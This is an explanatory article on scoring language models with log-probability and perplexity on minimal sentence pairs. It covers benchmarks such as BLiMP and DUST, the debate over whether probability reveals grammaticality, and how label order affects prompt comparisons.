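# Using language-model perplexity to compare minimally different sentences and prompts

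## Perplexity and minimal pairs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers test what a model has learned by checking whether it gives a correct text a higher probability than an incorrect one that differs in only one respect. English speakers accept "The author laughs" and reject "The author laugh", so a model that has learned how verbs agree with their subjects should give the first sentence the higher probability. The test requires no extra training and no questions to the model, but it does require access to the probabilities, which the makers of many commercial models do not release in full. Linguists and computer scientists first used it on grammar and later extended it to meaning and common sense. Their papers report the scores as log-probabilities, surprisals or perplexities, which are three ways of expressing the same measurement.

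### From token probabilities to perplexity

The models in question are autoregressive: they process text from left to right and, at each point, compute a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit a model reads and predicts, a word or a piece of one. The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for a whole text of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

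The upright bar means "given". Each factor is at most one, so the product for a long text soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. For that reason, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The sum is the text's log-probability, written L here, with natural logarithms throughout:

L = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

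Surprisal is the same quantity with its sign reversed, −L for a text and −log P for a single token, so an improbable token has a high surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp(−L / n) = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

The table gives a worked example with two sentences of four tokens each, counting the full stop as a token. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability in "The author laughs." | Surprisal | Probability in "The author laugh." | Surprisal |
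|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| author | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| laughs / laugh | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.002 | 6.215 |
| full stop | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Whole text | 0.000025 | 10.597 | 0.0000005 | 14.509 |

The log-probabilities are −10.597 for the correct sentence and −14.509 for the incorrect one. Dividing the surprisals by four and taking the exponential gives perplexities of 14.1 and 37.6. A perplexity of 14.1 means the model predicted the text about as well as if it had faced 14 equally likely tokens at each step. The correct sentence is 50 times as probable as the incorrect one. The verb accounts for a factor of 25 and the full stop for the other factor of two, because a whole-sentence score includes the tokens after the error.

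Log-probability and perplexity always rank two texts with the same number of tokens the same way, because with n fixed, perplexity falls whenever L rises. They can disagree when the token counts differ. Suppose a six-token sentence has a total surprisal of 12. Its log-probability, −12, is lower than the −10.597 of "The author laughs." But its average surprisal is 2, so its perplexity is 7.4, much better than the 14.1 of "The author laughs." Summed log-probability penalizes longer texts, and dividing by length introduces other distortions.

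The first factor in the chain rule, P(w₁), is the probability of a token with nothing before it, but a neural model needs at least one earlier token to make a prediction. Jurafsky and Martin solve this problem for simple word-counting models by putting a special symbol before every sentence, and large models use a start-of-text token in the same way. The start token adds nothing to the sum and does not count towards n. If it is missing, the first token of the text serves only as context and gets no score. According to a comment in the sample code of Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the calculation covers one token fewer than the text. In the example above, leaving "The" unscored would raise the perplexity of the correct sentence from 14.1 to 15.9. The order of the two sentences would stay the same because both begin with "The", but it can change when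 sentences begin differently.

### Minimal pairs, from one verb to whole sentences

A minimal pair is two texts that differ only in the property being tested, one correct and one incorrect. The name comes from phonology, the study of speech sounds, where it means two words that differ in a single sound, such as "let" and "lit".

If sentences below some probability counted as ungrammatical, any cut-off above zero would exclude some grammatical sentences, because there are infinitely many of them and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. A sentence's probability also depends on its length, its topic and how common its words are. Comparing two closely matched sentences largely holds these factors constant. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical account of why the remaining difference is evidence about grammar.

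Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, established this method for neural models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, stopped just before a present-tense verb, and compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Their language model was a small LSTM, a kind of recurrent network common before transformers. It gave the wrong form the higher probability in 6.78% of cases, against 0.83% for a similar network trained specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. On the hardest sentences, with several misleading nouns before the verb, the language model was less accurate than guessing. Even the best large language model of the time erred on 28.5% of sentences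 with one misleading noun.

Comparing the probabilities of single verbs works only when the error lies in one word and everything needed to detect it comes earlier in the sentence. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore compared the probabilities of complete sentences. One of their examples is the pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". The word "ever" needs a negative such as "no" before it, so the sentences differ in the first word but the error appears only at the fourth. The start token matters for this pair, because without it the first word would not be scored. Marvin and Linzen generated about 350,000 pairs from templates, which list the permitted words for each slot in a sentence.

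Marvin and Linzen proposed the test as a supplement to perplexity averaged over ordinary text, then the usual measure of language models. Most sentences are grammatically simple, so a model can reach a good average by predicting common word combinations and still fail on difficult grammar. They pointed to an earlier comparison in which a model with slightly better average perplexity made three times as many errors on hard agreement cases as the other model. A minimal pair uses the same arithmetic to compare two texts under one model, rather than two models on one text.

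### BLiMP

These early studies each covered a few constructions and scored them in different ways. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) brought this work together in one benchmark, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, called paradigms, which fall into 12 broader phenomena. These include agreement ("Rachelle had bought that chair" against "Rachelle had bought that chairs"), which verbs can take an object ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" against "Rose wasn't boasting Mark"), and how questions form.

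For every paradigm, a linguist wrote a template that fixes the order of phrases in both sentences. A script then filled the template from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, each labeled for grammar and meaning so that the script would combine only words that fit together. The two sentences have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one of them. Their token counts can still differ, because a model may split one of the two differing words into more pieces than the other. Some of the generated sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but Warstadt and colleagues accept them because both sentences in a pair are equally odd.

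Crowd workers in the United States who described themselves as native English speakers checked the labels. Twenty people judged each of five pairs from every paradigm, choosing the more acceptable sentence, which is the same task the models are given. The majority agreed with the intended label on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual judges agreed with it 88.6% of the time. A paradigm entered the benchmark only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, which excluded two paradigms.

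So people checked about five pairs in every thousand. Tang and Qu (2026) reexamined the released judgments, which cover 348 pairs, in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. In 19 of those pairs (5.5%), no more than half of the judges had chosen the intended sentence. For example, the judges split evenly between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". A model with a perfect BLiMP score would therefore agree with some labels that were without majority support among the judges.

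Tang and Qu also tested whether language models could take over the checking, and found evidence against it. They used pairs from BLiMP and a similar benchmark for Quebec French whose labels the human judges had supported. Ten open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the pairs that an AI checker rejected than on those it accepted. Removing the rejected pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points. The AI checker tends to make mistakes on the same sentences as the models under test, so it removes the evidence of their failures.

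Most later benchmarks have kept human judges. Minimal-pair benchmarks now exist for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish and other languages. In *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian benchmark, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) had at least 50 native speakers judge each of their hand-written pairs. When one sentence in a pair was meant to be ungrammatical, the speakers chose the other 96% of the time.

A model gets a BLiMP pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher total log-probability, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Other researchers score the same pairs differently. Misra (2022), in *minicons*, a software library for such tests, divides each log-probability by the number of tokens, and *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) uses perplexity. When both sentences in a pair have the same number of tokens, all three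 scores give the same result.

In the original study, GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, scored 81.5% overall, compared with 88.6% for individual people. It scored 89.0% on subject-verb agreement alone, but these results are now out of date. MultiBLiMP, a later benchmark, tests agreement in 101 languages, and *BLiMPPI* (2026) includes MultiBLiMP results for recent open models. One of these, Google's Gemma 27B, scores between 95.7% and 100% in each of seven languages, including Dutch, Greek and Urdu.

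### Three layouts

Researchers arrange the texts of a pair in three main ways.

| Layout | Correct version | Incorrect version |
|---|---|---|
| Two whole sentences | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Two continuations of one context | The teacher + is good. | The teacher + are good. |
| Labelled prompt | Matched: This is an underspecified sentence: "Don't spend too much." This is its more specified counterpart: "Don't spend too much cash." | Mismatched: This is an underspecified sentence: "Don't spend too much cash." This is its more specified counterpart: "Don't spend too much." |

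The casserole pair comes from BLiMP, and every token in it counts towards the score.

The teacher pair comes from *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024). The model uses the context before the plus sign to predict the continuation after it, and only the continuation is scored. For a context x and a continuation c, the chain rule gives L(x followed by c) = L(x) + L(c given x). Both versions share the term L(x), so the difference in log-probability is the same whether one scores the continuation alone or the whole text. With perplexity, including the context adds tokens to the average, which shrinks the gap and can reverse the order if the continuations differ in length. Evaluation software therefore separates the two calculations. *Perplexity*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes one scorer for all the tokens of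 a text and another for the final target tokens only. It also recommends sending the model raw text, without the role markers that chat systems add, because these distort the probabilities.

Comparing continuations can test meaning as well as grammar. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024), in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, gave models the sentence "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope" and compared two continuations beginning "That is", one saying that Andrei had a telescope and the other that Danny had one. Only the continuation about Andrei fits the sentence.

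The labelled prompt is from the same paper. An underspecified sentence leaves out something a reader needs to interpret it fully, such as what one should not spend too much of. "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash" are both acceptable sentences, so comparing their probabilities would not show whether a model can tell which is underspecified. Wildenburg and colleagues put both sentences into one prompt with the correct label on each, then swapped the sentences to make a mismatched prompt with the wrong labels. A model passes if the matched prompt has the lower perplexity. The two prompts contain the same words in a different order, so their token counts are normally equal and comparing log-probabilities gives the same result as comparing perplexities.

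In all three layouts the chance level is 50%, because a model whose probabilities were unrelated to the property under test would pick the correct one of two outcomes about half the time. On 1,000 independent pairs, such a model would usually score between 47% and 53%. The range is wider when many pairs come from one template and share most of their words. Scores far below 50% need an explanation as much as high ones do. In Marvin and Linzen's study, a model limited to five words at a time scored 6% on pairs like "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". Marvin and Linzen attribute this to the model in effect comparing "no students" with "most students" and giving the higher probability to the more common phrase.

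## What a difference in probability shows

One sentence can be more probable than another because it is grammatical, or because people more often have reason to express its meaning. Frequency alone led Marvin and Linzen's five-word model to make errors. Linguists have long distinguished grammaticality from probability. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is grammatical, although hardly anyone would have said it before he did. The same words in reverse order are just as unlikely but ungrammatical.

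Hu and colleagues work out when comparing probabilities can still show what a model has learned about grammar. They start from a simple account of how the sentences in a large collection of text (a corpus) come about.

### Message and grammaticality

A writer has a message m and puts it into words, either by the rules of the language (G = 1) or with an error (G = 0). The probability of a string s, which is any sequence of words, is a sum over all messages and both values of G:

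P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) × P(G | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message m, G is whether they make an error in doing so, P(G | m) is the probability of G given that message, and P(s | m, G) is the probability that they produce the string s given both.

The sum is manageable if each message has exactly one grammatical wording and each grammatical string has exactly one message. In real languages, different sentences can describe the same event, as "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" do. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the choice of wording, as well as the meaning, as part of the message, so these two sentences count as two messages. P(m) then includes everything that makes a grammatical sentence common or rare, including its length and the frequency of its words.

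Errors are rare and have about the same probability, ε, whatever the message. An error also leaves the string close to what the writer intended. At each step, the writer can make any of K equally likely errors. Given that the writer erred, a particular string one error away from the intended wording has a probability of about (1 − ε)/K, and each further error multiplies this by ε/K. Finally, no message a few errors away from the strings being compared is much more probable.

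Take a correct sentence and a version of it with one error, both expressing the message m. Their probabilities are

P(correct) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m)

P(incorrect) ≈ ε × (1 − ε)/K × P(m)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(m) and (1 − ε), which leaves K/ε. If writers err in one sentence in a hundred (ε = 0.01) and could make 20 different errors (K = 20), the correct sentence is 2,000 times as probable as the incorrect one. The gap in log-probability is log 2,000, or about 7.6 nats (natural-log units). This gap is the same for "The author laughs" as for Chomsky's sentence about green ideas, because the rarity of the message affects both members of a pair equally.

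These values of ε and K are illustrations, and Hu and colleagues don't estimate either. Some errors are much more common than others. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", a mistake people often make when a plural noun comes just before the verb. With ε = 0.05 and K = 5, the ratio falls to 100, or 4.6 nats. A model that reproduced its corpus perfectly would therefore show smaller gaps for common errors than for rare ones, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the model has learned the rule badly.

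The derivation describes a corpus, and it applies to a language model to the extent that the model has learned the corpus's probabilities. If a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence across many pairs like "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", that is evidence that it has learned verb agreement, because a model that hadn't would not be expected to favor the grammatical sentence consistently.

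### When the message outweighs the grammar

If the correct sentence expresses m₁ and the incorrect one is most likely a failed attempt at a different message, m₂, the message terms no longer cancel:

P(correct) / P(incorrect) ≈ (K/ε) × P(m₁)/P(m₂)

If K/ε is 2,000, the incorrect sentence is more probable than the correct one when its message is more than 2,000 times as probable. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". Only the first is grammatical, but few sentences are about anyone called Cordelia. The second could be a slip for "He went to the store himself" or "She went to the store herself". If those two messages together are 10,000 times as probable as the Cordelia message, the ungrammatical sentence is five times as probable as the grammatical one. A researcher scoring this pair would mark the model wrong even though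 it applied the full penalty for the error.

Their other example uses a real model, GPT-2. Choosing between "The" and "A", "moon" and "moons", and "emerge" and "emerges" gives eight strings, of which three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On average, GPT-2 assigns these three a lower surprisal than the other five. But it assigns "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", because people seldom write about several moons.

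To exclude such cases, Hu and colleagues define a meaning-matched pair as a grammatical string and an ungrammatical string that is almost certainly a failed attempt at the same message. A minimal pair, in their strict sense, is a meaning-matched pair with exactly one error. Two strings can differ by a single edit without meeting this definition. "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" differ by one letter, and Hu and colleagues count them among the seven minimal pairs in their set of eight strings. By their own definition the pair should not count, because "The moon emerge" is much more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges".

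Marvin and Linzen's pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here" has the same weakness. The closest grammatical version of the second sentence is "Most students have lived here", which means something quite different from the first.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs. The English pairs came mainly from BLiMP, SCaMP (67,000 plausible and 67,000 implausible pairs) and SyntaxGym, a smaller hand-written set. The Chinese pairs came mainly from ZhoBLiMP and SLING, which together have about 75,000. The researchers tested GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Meta's Llama-3-70B (70 billion) on the English pairs, and a small GPT-2 and an adapted Llama-3-8B on the Chinese pairs. All four are base models from before 2025.

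Under the framework, an ungrammatical string's log-probability is roughly its message's log-probability plus a constant. The log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences should therefore be correlated across pairs, and the correlation should be weaker where the two messages differ more. If grammar alone determined probability, every ungrammatical string would instead have a probability near zero.

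Hu and colleagues found strong positive correlations in both languages. They measured the distance between two messages with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors and places similar meanings close together. When they sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by this distance, the correlation generally weakened as the distance grew. This fits the framework but is weak evidence for it, because two sentences that differ by one word share most of their token probabilities whether or not the framework is right, and they share less as their wording diverges.

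The prediction about human judgment is more demanding. Within a minimal pair, the gap in log-probability should correlate with the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences, because the shared message cancels out of both gaps. This correlation, too, should weaken as the messages diverge. Hu and colleagues used existing ratings from people who had scored sentences one at a time on a seven-point scale. The English set had 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese set had 213 from a syntax textbook. Some pairs hardly matched, such as one that put a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore dropped the quarter of pairs that differed most in spelling.

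In both languages, the gaps in probability correlated with the gaps in ratings. The correlation weakened with distance in English, but the Chinese pairs showed no clear evidence of this. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in distance, that Chinese speakers' judgments might reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese vector model was worse. The small number of pairs may also matter, since dividing 213 pairs into ten groups leaves at most about 21 in each, too few to estimate a correlation with any precision. For now, only the English data support the claim that matched messages make the comparison more informative about human judgment.

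The last prediction is that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should overlap heavily when the sentences are pooled instead of compared in pairs, because differences between messages change probability much more than an error does. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. They tried five scores, including log-probability, its average per token, and versions that correct for how common the words are. Averaging over length helped somewhat, but no score reached an AUC above 0.75 with either English model. The same models gave the correct sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the minimal pairs.

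An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a model assigns every correct sentence a log-probability exactly 7.6 nats higher than its incorrect partner's, so it ranks every pair correctly. Suppose also that the log-probabilities of the messages follow a bell curve. The table shows what happens as the curve widens, for a pool in which half the sentences are grammatical.

| Standard deviation of message log-probability | Accuracy on pairs | AUC for the pooled sentences | Accuracy of the best single threshold |
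|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 100% | 0.86 | 78% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 0.70 | 65% |
| 20 nats | 100% | 0.61 | 58% |

The model's treatment of grammar is the same in every row, and only the variety of the messages changes. With enough variety, a single threshold does little better than chance.

### The dispute over a single threshold

The last column matters because other linguists regard such a threshold as the real test. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several OpenAI models whether each of 80 sentences was grammatical, and the models performed almost at chance. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, wrote a partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities of the two. Two of the same models, davinci2 and davinci3, scored at or near 100% on every construction except center embedding, where one clause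 sits inside another, as in "The mouse that the cat chased escaped". People did badly on that construction too, with 47.1% accuracy.

The lower a sentence's surprisal was relative to its partner's, the more people also accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. The exception for center embedding is compatible with the framework. Hu and colleagues note in their later paper that writers may make more errors in deeply nested sentences, and a higher error rate ε makes the expected gap smaller.

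Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this replaces a judgment about one sentence with a comparison between two. They argue that a sentence either breaks a rule of grammar or does not, and that people can tell which without comparing it to another. If surprisal carries information about grammaticality, some threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best possible threshold they found in the data from the two OpenAI models classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about as well as the models did when asked directly.

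Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, repeated the analysis with 13 open models on the original sentences and BLiMP, and found accuracies between 55% and 61%. They also argued that defending pairs as necessary to hold word frequency and meaning constant concedes their point, because a model that can tell good sentences from bad only by comparison already differs from people.

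Hu and colleagues accept the finding in their 2026 paper but reject the inference. Under their framework, a model can respond to every grammatical error as its corpus would lead one to expect and still have no probability threshold that reliably separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The table above includes such a model, and the accuracies that Leivada and colleagues report are close to those in the table's last row. The framework also explains why models almost always write grammatical sentences even though their probabilities separate good sentences from bad so poorly. With ε = 0.01, a model that samples from its own probabilities writes a grammatical sentence 99 times in 100, but a particular grammatical sentence can still be less probable than an unrelated ungrammatical one.

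The charge of a double standard is harder to settle. Hu and colleagues reply that a test should suit the abilities of whoever takes it. Researchers also often ask people to compare pairs of sentences. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) had participants choose between two sentences because ratings of single sentences depend on what people rated before. Choices between two sentences also give more statistical power than single ratings. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that even if grammaticality is all-or-nothing, the strength of a preference within a pair can reveal graded knowledge that agrees with human judgments.

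None of this addresses the observation that people can also judge a sentence on its own, while raw probability predicts those judgments poorly. Recent work suggests that the model contains the missing information even though the probability does not. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from two collections of text and made a damaged copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple linear classifier, known as a probe, to tell the originals from the damaged copies using only a base model's internal activations.

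The probe outperformed probability on English test sentences that linguists had labeled as acceptable or unacceptable, whether the sentences were compared in pairs or scored alone. It also worked to some extent in languages it had not been trained on. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, its AUC on single sentences was 0.83 in Swedish, against 0.66 for probability, and 0.65 in Russian, against 0.47. Probability still did better on Dutch minimal pairs, with 86% accuracy against the probe's 84%.

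Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found a similar result in 25 models with an even simpler method. They averaged a model's activations over grammatical sentences and over ungrammatical ones, then used the difference between the two averages to classify new sentences. The method also worked on types of error that were absent from the sentences used to compute the averages, and differences in other properties such as plausibility did not fully account for the separation.

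A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about grammaticality, but not that the model uses this information to predict text. Even so, these results weaken the argument that a model lacks knowledge of grammar if no probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They also support Leivada and colleagues' narrower claim that a sentence's probability does not reveal whether it is grammatical.

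### Pairs whose messages differ

Many researchers use the same comparison to test plausibility, factual knowledge or the meaning of a label. In these pairs, both members are usually grammatical and their messages differ by design, so the factor K/ε disappears and the ratio reduces to P(m₁)/P(m₂), the model's estimate of how much more often people express the first message than the second.

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of difference. They wrote 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending of each in several ways. "Water cold" breaks the rules of English word order, "cold tears" is grammatical but odd, and "cold laptops" violates the meaning of "glass of". They reasoned that if surprisal were a proxy for grammaticality,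 "water cold" should raise it most.

In all eight models that Leivada and colleagues tested, endings like "cold laptops" raised surprisal significantly more than word-order errors like "water cold". Endings like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the word-order errors in seven models, and more in the eighth. The researchers compare inferring ungrammaticality from surprisal to inferring too much salt from a diner's disgusted face, when too much oregano would produce the same expression. They acknowledge testing only one type of error of each kind. They add that the order "water cold" is normal in languages such as Spanish, and that the models may have learned this order too.

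This result is what we would expect from the framework. "Water cold" keeps the message but contains an error, while "cold laptops" is grammatical but has a message that almost nobody expresses. Nothing in the framework implies that the error should lower the probability more than the unusual message does. The result does not undermine grammatical tests with matched messages, but it shows how much they rely on the researcher to make sure beforehand that only grammar differs, since the score cannot show whether this is true.

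In a test of plausibility, the probability of the message is what we want to measure rather than a nuisance. Wang and colleagues found that probability distinguished plausible from implausible sentences better than their grammar probe did, the reverse of their result for grammar. Leivada and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Kauf and colleagues compared sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so word frequency favors neither. The models tended to give the possible event the higher probability. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

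Without such matching, a difference in probability can reflect a model's training text more than the world. Golan and colleagues searched Reddit comments for pairs of eight-word sentences on which two models disagreed. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a log-probability of −32.26 and "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" one of −50.72. When asked which sentence they were more likely to encounter, all ten participants chose the one about rust. Neither sentence contains a grammatical error, so within the framework the whole gap of 18 nats comes from the messages. That is more than twice the 7.6 nats by which an error lowered the log-probability in the earlier illustration.

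Applying the formula for errors to a factual pair, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the same sentence with "Sydney", treats the false sentence as a failed attempt to state the true one. This further assumes that false statements are rare and about equally rare for every fact. The assumption fails because people repeat popular misconceptions, quote them to correct them, and write fiction. The true sentence will usually be more probable, because writers mostly get well-known facts right, but a model that has learned its corpus perfectly can still give a common misconception a higher probability. A wrong answer on such a pair may mean that the model lacks the fact, or that it has learned how often people get the fact wrong.

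Labelled prompts come closer to matched messages than most factual pairs do. In Wildenburg and colleagues' design, the matched and mismatched prompts share their wording, so the rarity of the sentences largely cancels out. The messages still differ because the two prompts make opposite claims about which sentence is underspecified, and the test is meant to detect that difference. But swapping the sentences also changes their order, and a model may assign a higher probability to one order for reasons unrelated to the labels.

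## Prompts that label two sentences: order and phrasing

Wildenburg and colleagues built DUST, a dataset of sentence pairs, to test whether language models recognize underspecified sentences. They ran every pair through several versions of the labelled prompt, varying the order of the sentences and the wording of the labels.

### The sentences in DUST

DUST contains 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each with a more specified counterpart. It follows a classification by the linguist Markus Egg, who sorted such sentences by whether their possible readings share a grammatical structure and whether the parts keep the same meaning across readings. The 53 sentences of type 1 meet both conditions. For example, "Andrei approached Danny; Yevgeni, too" leaves open whether Yevgeni also approached Danny or Andrei also approached Yevgeni. The 148 sentences of type 2 have readings with different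 structures. In "Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope", the telescope may be in Andrei's hand or in the bag. The 1,922 sentences of type 3 have one structure but leave some of the content open, as "Don't spend too much" does.

The sentences of types 1 and 2, and 36 of type 3, come from a collection that a program generated from templates, with images showing the possible readings. Wildenburg and colleagues used these to write the counterparts. Another 273 sentences come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out who or what a pronoun refers to. For these, they changed the gender or number of one candidate, so that "Sue beat Sally because she had such a bad start" became "Sue beat John because he had such a bad start".

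The remaining 1,613 sentences, three quarters of the dataset, come from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides. An editor later inserted a word or phrase into each one, and the researchers treat the earlier version as underspecified and the edited one as its counterpart. DUST grew out of a master's thesis, *Investigations into Semantic Underspecification in Language Models*, in which Wildenburg (2023) explains that some of the earlier versions were ungrammatical. Filtering by an automatic grammar score reduced an initial 5,000 sentences to these 1,613. Accuracy on the whole dataset therefore mostly measures whether a model can tell an instruction from the same instruction with a word or phrase added.

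### The prompts

Wildenburg and colleagues wrote a matched and a mismatched prompt for every pair. They worded the labels in four ways, partly because the term "underspecified" may not have appeared in a model's training data.

| Label for the underspecified sentence | Label for its counterpart |
|---|---|
| underspecified | more specified |
| ambiguous | unambiguous |
| contains little information | contains a lot of information |
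| contains little detail | contains a lot of detail |

They also reversed the presentation order. The reversed matched prompt starts with a label such as "This is a sentence that contains a lot of detail", followed by "Don't spend too much cash". The label for little detail then introduces "Don't spend too much". The wording has to change slightly with the order, because "its counterpart" makes sense only in the second label.

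The score was the product of the perplexities of the individual tokens. This equals the inverse of the probability of the whole prompt, so it ranks two prompts the same way log-probability does.

The paper counts 33,968 input pairs, from 2,123 sentence pairs, four phrasings and four orders, but it describes only two orders. Its published accuracies show that four is right. Type 1 has 53 sentence pairs, which would give 848 comparisons with four orders and 424 with two. The best model's accuracy on type 1 was 0.8455, which is 717 out of 848, and no whole number out of 424 gives it. Three of the other four models' accuracies also fit only 848, and the fourth fits both.

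Each phrasing therefore produced four comparisons per sentence pair. The paper does not define them, but comparing each of two matched prompts with each of two mismatched prompts would yield four. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of DUST's three creators, later used a simpler scheme in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* They combined four phrasings with two presentation orders, which gives eight comparisons per pair.

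### Where the difference comes from

Write A for the label of the underspecified sentence, B for the label of its counterpart, and u and s for the two sentences. With A first, the matched prompt is A u B s and the mismatched prompt is A s B u. Both start with the same label, so its probability drops out of the comparison. By the chain rule, the rest of the difference in log-probability has three parts:

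first sentence: log P(u | A) − log P(s | A)

second label: log P(B | A u) − log P(B | A s)

second sentence: log P(s | A u B) − log P(u | A s B)

The table gives invented values, in nats, for "Don't spend too much" (u) and "Don't spend too much cash" (s), in both presentation orders.

| First label | Prompt | First sentence | Second label | Second sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Matched | −15.0 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −24.2 |
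| Underspecified | Mismatched | −19.6 | −4.4 | −4.4 | −28.4 |
| Underspecified | Difference | +4.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 | +4.2 |
| More specified | Matched | −19.1 | −4.1 | −3.9 | −27.1 |
| More specified | Mismatched | −15.6 | −4.3 | −5.4 | −25.3 |
| More specified | Difference | −3.5 | +0.2 | +1.5 | −1.8 |

The first sentence has a surprisal of 15 to 20 nats, but the second has only four or five, because the context already contains an almost identical sentence and language models give a high probability to repeating a passage from their context. Once "Don't spend" has appeared again, "too much" is close to certain. Most of the remaining surprisal falls on the opening words, before it is clear that the sentence is a copy, and on the point where the two sentences differ, with "cash" in place of a full stop or the reverse.

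This is why order matters so much. "Don't spend too much cash" is the less probable sentence because it is longer and more specific. Its rarity counts in full when it comes first, adding about four nats in the table, but copying removes most of that when it comes second. If the two sentences were unrelated, the rarer one would have roughly the same surprisal in either position, and the gap would largely cancel within a single comparison.

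The split also shows how little of the score depends on comparing the sentences. When the model predicts the first sentence, its context contains only the label, so that part of the difference measures whether a vague sentence becomes more probable after the word "underspecified". The contrast between the two sentences can affect only the probability of the text after the first sentence.

### Label effect and order effect

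In the example, the matched prompt is 4.2 nats more probable than the mismatched one when the underspecified label comes first, and 1.8 nats less probable when it comes second. Let L now stand for the label effect, the gain in log-probability from having the right labels on the sentences, and O for the order effect, the gain from having the underspecified sentence first. Then

underspecified label first: L + O = 4.2

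more specified label first: L − O = −1.8

Adding the two equations gives L = 1.2, and subtracting them gives O = 3. The order effect changes sign because the underspecified sentence comes first in the matched prompt for one order and in the mismatched prompt for the other. A model unaffected by the labels would assign lower perplexity to the same sentence order in both comparisons, so it would pass one and fail the other.

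The model in the example also passes one comparison and fails the other, so its accuracy is 50%. Yet the summed difference is 2.4 nats in favor of the right labels, or 1.2 per comparison, which corresponds to a probability ratio of 3.3. A sentence pair scores 100% over the two orders if L is positive and larger than the size of O, and 0% if L is negative and larger in size than O. In all other cases it scores 50%, whether the model links the labels to the right sentences or the wrong ones.

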